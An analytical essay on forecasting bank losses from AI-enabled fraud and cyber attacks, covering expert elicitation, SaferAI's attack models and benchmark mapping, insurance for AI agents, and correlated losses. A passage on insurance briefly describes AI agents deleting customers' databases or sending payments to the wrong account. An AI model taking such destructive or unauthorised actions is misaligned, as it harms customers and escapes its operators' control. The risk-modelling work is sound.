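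The doubling is a reason for some caution. Résumés may measure AI investment poorly, which would make the plain estimate too low. But the 2010 ties might also be linked to losses in other ways. Banks that recruited from leading research universities may have done more trading and sold more complex products, businesses that regulators were fining heavily during this period. The controls for income sources and earlier losses only partly address this concern. The instrument also has only one value per bank, so the second step in effect compares 36 banks rather than hundreds of independent quarters.

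Two other tests make a causal link more plausible. Comparing each bank only with itself over time reduces the coefficient to 4.3, or about 16% higher losses, which is still significant. Future hiring of AI staff doesn't predict current losses, as it might if losses drove the hiring. Losses rose about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff and then the effect faded, which McLemore and Mihov interpret as early problems with new systems. If so, a forecaster who treated the 24% increase as permanent would overestimate losses at banks that had stopped expanding.

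Risk management seems to matter a great deal. McLemore and Mihov had an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were for 17 of the groups. Among groups in the upper half of the index, having more AI staff was associated with lower losses. This result is less certain because the index ended in 2013 and they assumed its values stayed the same until 2018.

The study counts the banks' own AI specialists, so it offers no direct evidence about criminals who use AI. Its data end before chatbots and cheap voice cloning, and in the period they cover, the specialists mostly worked on older kinds of machine learning. The link between AI staffing and external fraud may reflect online banking, because a bank that moves its customers online early needs more AI staff and also gives fraudsters more ways in.

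Estimating the effect of criminals' use of AI in the same way would require data on how much each bank's attackers use it. That use would also have to vary between banks for reasons unrelated to their defences. Nobody appears to collect such data, so for now forecasters have to rely on expert estimates of AI's effect on attacks.

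## What can be estimated when there is no loss history?

A forecaster with no record of past losses can still ask experts how often an event might happen, what it would cost and how much AI would change both. Banks have long done this and call it scenario analysis. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built a more elaborate version for AI-enabled cyber attacks. Insurers have a similar problem with companies' own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Unlike a loss database, these methods can describe a future that differs from the past, but there is very little to check the results against.

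### How banks turn opinions into numbers

Suppose a bank's head of payments thinks a deepfake call will trick staff into a large transfer about once every two years. They estimate that a typical case would cost €2 million and one in 20 would cost more than €10 million. A lognormal distribution that matches both figures has a σ of about 0.98 and an average loss of €3.2 million, so the expected loss is 0.5 × €3.2 million, or €1.6 million a year. The modeller can then simulate annual losses as in the loss distribution approach (LDA).

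The average loss depends heavily on the bad case, which the expert knows least about. If one loss in 20 exceeds €20 million instead of €10 million, the average rises by 65% to €5.3 million.

For extreme losses the problem is worse. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) gives a formula that turns an expert's opinion about one probability into a tail index, ξ. If the expert thinks that one in 100 of the losses above $1 million will exceed $100 million, ξ is 1. If the expert thinks it is one in 50, ξ is about 1.18. Hardly anyone could say with confidence which of the two is right, but for a bank with ten losses a year above $1 million, going from the first to the second raises the once-in-1,000-years loss from $10 billion to $51 billion.

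Bühlmann and colleagues call scenario analysis "very subjective" on its own and argue that banks should combine it with loss data. They report that banks often did this with improvised weights. For example, a bank might fit separate severity curves to its own losses, other banks' losses and its experts' scenarios, then blend the three.

### Weighing an expert against the data

Bayesian statistics offers a more consistent way to combine expert opinion with observed events. The modeller treats the yearly rate λ as unknown, describes the expert's opinion of it with a probability distribution, and updates that distribution as events occur. The gamma distribution is convenient for Poisson counts. It has a shape parameter a and a rate parameter b, and its average is a/b. The shape acts like a number of events already seen, and the rate parameter like the number of years it took to see them.

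The head of payments expects 0.5 events a year. If the modeller gives that opinion the weight of four years of data, the gamma distribution has a shape of 2 and a rate of 4. The bank then suffers three events in two years. The modeller adds the events to the shape and the years to the rate:

updated rate = (2 + 3) / (4 + 2) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83 events a year

This is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the expert's estimate of 0.5 losses a year and one-third on the recorded rate of 1.5. With an average loss of €3.2 million, the expected annual loss rises from €1.6 million to €2.7 million.

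The weight of four years was a choice, and the answer changes with it:

| Weight of the expert's opinion | Shape and rate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.50 a year |
| 1 year of data | 0.5 and 1 | 1.17 a year |
| 4 years | 2 and 4 | 0.83 a year |
| 10 years | 5 and 10 | 0.67 a year |
| 20 years | 10 and 20 | 0.59 a year |

The modeller can set the weight by asking the expert for a range. A shape of 2 and a rate of 4 put 90% of the probability between 0.09 and 1.19 events a year, or from one event in 11 years to slightly more than one a year. An expert who gives a range of 0.27 to 0.79 is claiming to know as much as 20 years of data would show. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so this method probably gives experts too much weight. The three events don't prove the expert wrong, because the wider distribution gave an 11% chance of three or more in two years.

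Bühlmann and colleagues apply the same idea to the tail of the severity distribution and calculate the weights from the data. The weight on a cell's own estimate grows with its number of losses and with the true differences between the bank's cells. In their invented example, that weight is about 0.45 with ten losses and 0.91 with 100. The remaining weight goes to a bank-wide estimate, which is an average of the bank's and the industry's estimates.

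These formulas assume that the true rate is constant, which is a problem when the modeller consults an expert because AI is changing it. Suppose an expert expects cheap voice cloning to raise the rate to two events a year, and the modeller gives that opinion the weight of four years of data. The bank recorded five events in the past ten years. The formula gives (8 + 5) / (4 + 10), or 0.93 events a year, less than half of what the expert expects, because the ten years of records have more weight than the opinion. To correct for this, the modeller has to leave out the years before the change or count each of them as a fraction of a year.

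### SaferAI's nine attack models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, which published them in December 2025. Each one estimates the expected yearly damage worldwide from one kind of attack:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They chose the nine from the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, with advice from four security experts. They kept attacks that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

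| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Lone amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Up, the largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | Small and mid-sized organisations | Up |
| Theft and sale of login details | One to three people | Small and mid-sized firms | Up |
| Denial of service | Professional criminal group | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Up |
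| Ransomware, small firm | About ten professionals | Revenue of $10–50 million | Up |
| Ransomware, large firm | About ten professionals | Revenue of $250 million–$1 billion | Down |
| Sabotage, smaller utility | Leading state-level institution | Regional power company | Up |
| Sabotage, larger utility | Leading state-level institution | Multi-state power company | Up |
| Espionage | Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Down |

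The first six cover the group of targets that includes financial firms. None of the nine covers deepfake calls or investment scams, and investment scams account for most of the losses the FBI tags as AI-related, so the models cover cyber attacks much better than fraud.

Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success by splitting it into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They assumed that an attacker must succeed at every stage, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages at 70% each, an attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, nearly twice as often.

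Modest changes in the other inputs multiply too. In an invented example, 100 attackers make 20 attempts each, 17% succeed and each success costs $500,000, so the total loss is about $168 million. If AI brings 30% more attackers, 30% more attempts from each, the higher chance of success and 20% more damage per success, the total is about $665 million, almost four times as much. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the four inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the total could as easily be wrong by a factor of four.

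Murray and colleagues start from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. They took most of the baseline figures from two or three years of reports by police, government agencies, security firms and the press, and an outside expert reviewed each model. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, so the number of attempts and the chance of success are especially hard to estimate. Values for the same statistic often differed widely between sources.

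### From test scores to attack estimates

To represent AI's effect, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models. They ranked Cybench's 40 puzzles from hacking competitions by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked its tasks with help from language models and asked an expert to check part of the ranking. For each input, they asked what its value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

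AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so a score has to be converted into a place on this scale. In the best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had, the AI solved five tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

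Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters most for fraud, because an AI's skill at hacking puzzles is poor evidence of how well it can impersonate a chief executive.

The estimates for small-firm ransomware came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate 50 values, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion between the two rounds. Estimating this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according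 to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced the experts by playing five imaginary specialists. It also made estimates for small-firm ransomware so that they could be compared with the human experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, its estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the experts' estimate of AI's effect on total damage could be more than ten times the language model's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low, or the nine experts' estimates may have been much too high, and the comparison can't show which.

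The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from distributions fitted to that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Many repetitions produce a distribution of yearly damage. Using one expert per repetition preserves any correlation between inputs, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect costly attacks.

For quantities, the average of the fitted distribution is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are its limits and m is the most likely value. If the baseline for attackers has limits of 100 and 800 and a most likely value of 150, the average is 250. This is far above the most likely value because the range extends much further above 150 than below it.

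### What the nine models found

Expected damage with the best AI of late 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The count of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds because Murray and colleagues chose attacks they expected AI to help with.

The two falls are partly due to the method. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's. In the example above, if the most likely number of attackers rose from 150 to 180 but the limits narrowed to 150 and 250, the reported average would drop from 250 to 187 even though the best guess had risen by 20%.

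No single input explained the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one. In the ransomware estimates, AI greatly increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. If that holds for banks, losses would probably rise at small regional banks before they rise at large ones. Given where the estimates came from, I would treat this as a hypothesis to test.

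The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their probabilities stayed closer together, perhaps only because a probability can't go above 1. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another gave a value only a third of the baseline. Some of the experts furthest from the group gave wide ranges and others gave narrow ones. Across the nine, the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of the range was between 0.08 and 0.8. The simulation uses every range as given, so an overconfident outlier has as much influence as a careful one.

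Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are better suited to relative questions, such as which defence to strengthen first.

### Benchmarks that AI has outgrown

SaferAI chose Cybench partly because AI models had not yet come close to solving all of it. The best score in October 2025 was about 55%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it tried, in all ten attempts at each, and said that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. On this half of the mapping, a real model matched the hypothetical AI at the top of SaferAI's scale within about six months.

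Whether the Cybench benchmark is saturated also depends on the rules of the test. *CT0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, solved 27 of 33 challenges with three attempts at each. When the benchmark was split into 171 guided steps, with one attempt at each and a small budget, the best score was 56.1%. SaferAI's experts, however, based their estimates on the tasks alone.

SaferAI could switch to another benchmark, but top scores on several of the alternatives it had considered are also approaching the maximum. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists best scores of 83.6 on CyberGym and 93 on CVE-Bench. There are harder tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym as newer benchmarks on which scores can still rise, and BIS reports that Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level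 tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute. With each switch, SaferAI would have to ask the experts again, which takes eight weeks per scenario, and the new benchmark might not stay useful any longer than Cybench did.

Tying the estimates to an underlying measure of ability would be more durable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. New, harder tasks can then extend the top of the scale. But experts might find it even harder to say what an abstract ability score means for a real attack.

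Because Cybench is saturated, the model can't reflect progress beyond the top of its scale, so a much stronger AI in 2027 would get the same Cybench-based estimates as Mythos Preview. A forecaster who updates only the Cybench score will also capture only part of the change in the total, because estimated damage depended far more on BountyBench scores, according to SaferAI's summary. An estimate for today's AI therefore needs an up-to-date BountyBench result as well.

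The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work, so its Cybench score shows what AI can do but is little evidence of what criminals had in April 2026. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get access, but experts would have to guess that too.

### Would it be simpler to ask about the total?

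In a discussion below SaferAI's summary, a critic argued that experts would give better estimates if researchers described the AI to them and asked directly for the yearly damage. His main reason was that the nine models leave out how criminals and victims react. If attacks become very profitable, far more criminals will join in, and if victims lose too much money, they will improve their defences. Experts estimating the total can allow for both reactions, which a fixed chain of multiplied inputs can't do.

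SaferAI's researchers agreed that the fixed inputs are probably the biggest weakness for now, but they defended the detailed questions. Experts told them that narrow questions were easier to answer, and older research on eliciting opinions found that breaking a question down gave better estimates. Experts who answer only one broad question may also each be imagining a different attack. The critic replied that agreement on narrow facts can hide disagreement about how to combine them.

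For a forecast of total losses, I think the critic has the better case. The IMF working paper's estimate of cyber losses went wrong mainly because it combined two sources, and SaferAI's models multiply more inputs from more sources. The detailed models are more useful to a bank that wants to know which defence to pay for. Researchers could settle the question by having some experts use each approach and comparing both sets of answers with later losses. SaferAI says it would like to try both approaches and has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

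### Pricing AI agents before anyone has claimed

Insurers face a similar problem with AI agents that delete a customer's database or send a payment to the wrong account. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual approach of offering a little cover, then expanding it as claims improve the insurer's estimates, won't work. The length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims come from systems that customers no longer use.

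Trout and co-authors propose that insurers test a customer's agent before selling the policy and use the scores as "quasi-actuarial data", adjusted for the agent's design and safeguards. This is easier than forecasting crime in one respect, because an insurer can examine its customer's agent but not a criminal's. The insurer would still have to translate test scores into sums of money, a step for which SaferAI had to ask experts. Trout works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in showing that such cover is possible.

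Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to supply the link with rules. They price each episode, meaning one task that an agent does for one customer, from a log of the agent's actions. Actions that can't be undone raise the risk score most. The rules convert the score and the customer's circumstances into an expected claim:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

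Suppose the probability of a claim is 0.1%, the loss would be $500,000, and the evidence would tie 80% of it to the agent. The customer keeps 10% of the loss, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. The expected claim is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.9 × ($500,000 − $50,000), or $324. The premium adds a margin and a charge for the worst 5% of outcomes.

There are no claims from which to estimate S, so Xu and colleagues take it from scenarios and test the resulting prices on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes. Charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, compared with $569 for their method. The flat price would undercharge financial firms by up to $55,000 per episode.

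The $569 figure shows that the method is consistent with its own assumptions, since the same rules produced the losses it was used to predict. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 results from the rules, which makes the results plausible but doesn't show that losses would follow them. The test on real logs is more informative. In 5,000 records of AI agents working on software, a failed run had a 64% chance of getting a higher risk score than a successful one, compared with 50% by chance. That is a modest signal, and it concerns failed coding tasks, which are very different from claims.

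Xu and colleagues designed their method so that an insurer can replace the scenario losses with real claims as they arrive, which is its best feature. Pricing each customer separately doesn't help when one faulty update harms many customers at once.

### How these models compare with an LDA

Unlike an LDA fitted to past losses, an expert model can represent a type of attack that hasn't happened yet, or a rate that is about to triple, and it shows where the change comes from. A bank could use a model like SaferAI's to estimate what would happen if the number of attackers doubled while its own defences halved the attackers' chance of success.

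A standard LDA's range reflects only chance variation, whereas SaferAI's simulation gives a range for the average year that reflects uncertainty about the inputs. The simulation doesn't generate individual losses, so it can't produce a VaR. Murray and colleagues add that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which experts are unlikely to allow for when they estimate an average. A modeller could combine the methods by drawing the rate and the average loss from the experts' distributions and then simulating a year of individual losses. The resulting range would be wide but would include both kinds of uncertainty.

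A bank can use expert estimates of AI's effect on the number of frauds without trusting the dollar figures. Suppose it has 20 frauds a year and its experts think AI will double that to 40, with a 90% range of about 27 to 56. A gamma distribution with a shape of 20 and a rate of 0.5 represents this estimate, which then counts as much as half a year of data. If the bank records 12 frauds in the next six months, the estimate falls to (20 + 12) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 32 a year. If it records 24 over the full year, the estimate falls to about 29. The experts' opinion affects the forecast less as data accumulate, and the bank finds out within a year whether they were roughly right.

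The same approach would work for some of SaferAI's inputs. Banks already record many attempted frauds and how many they block, so they could compare the experts' estimates of attempts and success rates with real counts every quarter. The damage from a rare, very large attack would remain a guess for much longer.

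## What if many losses have the same cause?

When many losses share a cause, the expected yearly total stays the same but the worst years become far worse. The standard loss distribution approach misses this because it assumes that losses are independent. AI could link losses if thousands of firms rely on one AI provider or run software with the same flaw, or if one criminal group uses the same tool against all of them. Modellers can seldom estimate the strength of these links from past losses, so their results depend heavily on assumptions.

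### A thousand firms and one cause

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any given year. The expected total is $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are linked. If the losses are independent, about ten firms lose money in a typical year, and the total reaches $18 million only about once in 100 years. If they all come from a single event that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the total is usually zero, but about once in 100 years it is $1 billion.

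| How the losses arise | Expected total | Reached once in 100 years | Reached once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $18 million | $21 million |
| Mostly independently, with a 0.1% chance of a shared cause | $10 million | $17 million | $1 billion |
| Independently, but one year in ten is dangerous for everyone | $10 million | $64 million | $72 million |
| Always from a shared cause | $10 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |

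In the second row, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own and a 0.1% chance of the shared one. The once-in-100-years total drops slightly, so the firms would seem safer to anyone who looked only at that level. In the third row, each firm's chance of a loss is 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, perhaps because a new attack tool has spread.

The variance of the total shows why weak links matter. For n firms that each lose L with probability p:

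Var[S] = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] × L²

Here ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses. When ρ is zero, the standard deviation is $3.1 million. In the third row ρ is only 0.023, but the formula multiplies it by 999, so the standard deviation rises to $15.3 million.

Real attacks fall between these extremes. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling company CyberCube, describes an attacker who used AI-assisted tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in at least 55 countries early that year. The attacker exploited weak passwords, not a software flaw, so the victims were linked by poor password practices. In the Japanese attack that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, the victims shared a service provider.

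Insurers worry most about the failure of an AI provider. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after release, and every user lost access at once. Few firms can have come to depend on it in that time, so the episode is a poor guide to what a long outage would cost. Such an outage also isn't an AI-enabled loss, since no criminal used AI to cause it. Shared flaws and shared attack tools matter more for fraud and cyber attacks.

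### How modellers link losses

The simplest way to model this is with a common risk factor, a random quantity that affects every firm. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a review of cyber models, cites work from 2005 in which the factor is a vulnerability shared by all the firms in a portfolio. The method in the third row of the table works in much the same way, as does the negative binomial distribution, whose yearly rate varies randomly.

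In the model from *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (2020), one attack can hit two lines of business at once and raise the rate of further attacks on both. The examples use assumed values for the rates and sizes of these attacks, so they show how such contagion would affect a premium but not how much of it occurs.

A bank that has a loss distribution for each cell can connect the distributions with a copula, a function that describes how the percentiles of several quantities move together. The computer draws a linked pair of percentiles, such as the 98th for external fraud and the 95th for system failures. It then looks up the total yearly loss at each percentile in the matching cell's distribution and adds the two. Basel II's fallback rule of adding up the cells' VaRs amounts to drawing the same percentile for every cell.

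The choice of copula matters most for losses so rare that there are no data on them. Suppose two cells have a correlation of 0.5. Under the Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell curve, both have a once-in-20-years loss in the same year about once in 83 years. Under a t copula with four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes more common, this happens about once in 59 years. For once-in-1,000-years losses, it happens about once in 18,000 years under the Gaussian copula and once in 3,800 under the t copula. No bank could use its records to distinguish these two copulas, even at the once-in-20-years level.

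Shevchenko says this approach is probably the most flexible, but notes that it complicates insurance because one policy may cover several cells up to a single limit.

### Why loss records hide the links

In the second row of the table, there is a 99% chance that ten years of records contain no shared event, in which case they would look just like records from independent firms. In the third row, there is a 35% chance that ten years include no dangerous year. Shevchenko says that modellers need short periods such as quarters to calibrate a copula. Shorter periods give them more data points but don't add any shared events.

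Comparing individual firms doesn't reveal the link between their losses either. In the third row, any two given firms both lose money in the same year about once in 3,100 years, compared with once in 10,000 if their losses were independent. The link is visible only in the totals for a large group, and only to someone who knows what caused each loss.

Insurers are well placed to spot a shared cause because they handle claims from many firms, but most of them don't track AI as a cause. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that AI ranks second among the risks that worry businesses but outside the top 20 in claims data. Allianz says this is because AI losses are filed under cyber, product liability and directors' liability claims. If so, one faulty model could cause claims in three departments without anybody connecting them. Insurers also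 can't easily see the exposure beforehand. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for.

Estimates of the links between losses have depended on the method. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) used Advisen's loss data and found that robust estimators, which limit the influence of extreme losses, gave higher correlations than the ordinary formula. The resulting premiums also varied, with stronger links making them lower, the opposite of what happens in the thousand-firm example. This is probably because the losses are heavy-tailed. When the tail index is above 1, spreading exposure across independent losses adds risk, as in the earlier example of two merging banks, so a portfolio of losses that move together can be safer.

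### Which AI risks fail the tests of insurability?

Malavasi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much wealth an insurer would need to cover a financial company with $1 billion in capital, paying up to $100 million per loss. The insurer could be fairly small if it covered misuse of personal data to contact people, but to cover malicious data breaches, where the fitted tail had an infinite mean, it would need more than 485 million times the company's wealth. They conclude that heavy tails, and tails that change quickly, could make cyber insurance unworkable for both insurers and buyers.

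That figure is hard to take literally. The policy never pays more than $100 million per loss, so the expected claim is finite however heavy the tail is. In the paper's equations, an insurer needs that much wealth only when the premium barely exceeds the expected claims, so the figure mostly reflects what the modelled customer would pay. The calculation also covers one customer at a time, so it doesn't measure what happens when many claim together. The paper's regressions are more relevant here, because they found that companies exposed to malicious breaches that spread between firms had more malicious breaches, and a heavier tail, than companies that suffered only isolated breaches.

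In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (May 2026), Leung, Zhang and colleagues applied a classical test of insurability to AI risks. An insurable loss should happen by chance, have a probability and size that the insurer can assess, be independent of other customers' losses, have a limited maximum, have an affordable premium, and not be caused deliberately by the customer. False statements by an AI system met all six conditions. The failure of a shared AI model failed three of them: independence, a limited maximum and affordability. Leung and colleagues consider independence and affordability decisive.

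Suppose an insurer covers all thousand firms, holds enough money to pay a once-in-100-years total of claims, and has to earn 10% a year on whatever it holds beyond the expected claims. If the losses are independent, it needs an extra $8 million, so each firm pays $800 on top of its $10,000 expected claim. If they all have a single cause, it needs an extra $990 million, which raises the premium to $109,000, and few firms would pay that for a 1% chance of receiving $1 million.

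The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied the test to generative AI as a whole in 2025 and got a different list. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), it judged that the technology fails on the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. Independence wasn't among the outright failures. The two lists are compatible, since Leung and colleagues assessed separate risks rather than the whole technology. Both rest on judgement, because dedicated AI policies have produced hardly any published claims data. Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a serious failure at an AI provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market.

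### Exclusions, limits and dedicated cover

By late 2025, insurers had begun asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. The insurance data company Verisk issued optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. Hinton also reports that RAND, a research organisation, had no data on how many insurers had adopted the new exclusions. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion, for any use of AI, including a company's statements about it. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests.

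Most of this has little to do with fraud. Verisk's exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and a fake call that leads to a bank transfer involves none of them. Payment fraud usually falls under crime policies. Leung and colleagues found that insurers and customers can still dispute whether an AI-generated message counts as a "direct" communication under those policies. RAND put the largest group of insurers in neither camp because their policies don't mention AI.

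A smaller group sells cover for AI specifically:

| Insurer | What it covers | Start or latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI that performs worse than promised | 2018 |
| Coalition | Fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes | March 2024 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, up to $25 million | Limit raised January 2026 |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million | Launched July 2025 |
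| Testudo | Liability of companies that use generative AI | January 2026 |

Coalition announced a separate endorsement in December 2025 to pay for the response to a deepfake. Leung and colleagues point out that such cover may pay for the response, but whether the stolen money is covered still depends on the wording of the crime policy.

Even with a $25 million limit on each policy, an insurer with 1,000 customers could owe $25 billion after one event. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many insurers' customers. A catastrophe bond, which passes extreme losses to investors, would need an agreed trigger, and an outage at an AI provider may not match the insured losses closely enough to serve as one. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start by capping the total they will pay for one provider's failure, or by excluding it. Trout and colleagues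 are more optimistic and think cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

For a bank that forecasts losses after insurance, a change in insurance terms is another shared cause. If all its insurers add an AI exclusion at the next renewal, its net losses could rise even if crime stays the same.

### Do many small frauds need a dependence model?

Links between losses may matter much less for the yearly total of ordinary fraud. Laux and colleagues observe that criminals tailor a deepfake fraud like Arup's to one organisation, while an AI-enabled worm could hit many at once. Malavasi and colleagues found that spillover between companies significantly raised the frequency of only three of their 14 event types: malicious breaches, lost or stolen data, and unauthorised contact or disclosure. Phishing and identity fraud weren't among them. This finding is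 only limited support, because a public record may show one gang's 30 frauds as 30 unrelated events.

The FBI's AI-tagged complaints allow a rough test. With the earlier assumption that σ is 2, independent losses give the yearly total a standard deviation of 4.9% of its mean. If the complaints instead come from separate campaigns with 50 victims each, the standard deviation rises only to 6.8%, because the uneven size of individual losses already causes most of the variation. Campaigns would need about 1,000 victims each to raise it to 22%, which is roughly the effect of letting the yearly rate vary by 20%. The $129 million in the New York case equals only about 4% of one year's reported losses from business email compromise.

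A modeller forecasting a national fraud total can reasonably ignore the links between individual cases and concentrate on the trend. This would be a mistake for large cyber attacks, and it can fail for small frauds too. For example, the $4 billion Brazilian payment-slip fraud consisted of transactions that averaged only about $8,000 each.

A single bank is more exposed than a country because its customers all rely on the same controls. If voice cloning can defeat the bank's telephone check for one customer, it can probably do so for thousands. If criminals took €2,000 from each of 5,000 customers and the bank refunded them, it would lose €10 million, but each loss would be below the €20,000 reporting threshold. Unless the bank records the losses as one event, its model will treat them as thousands of independent small losses or leave them out.
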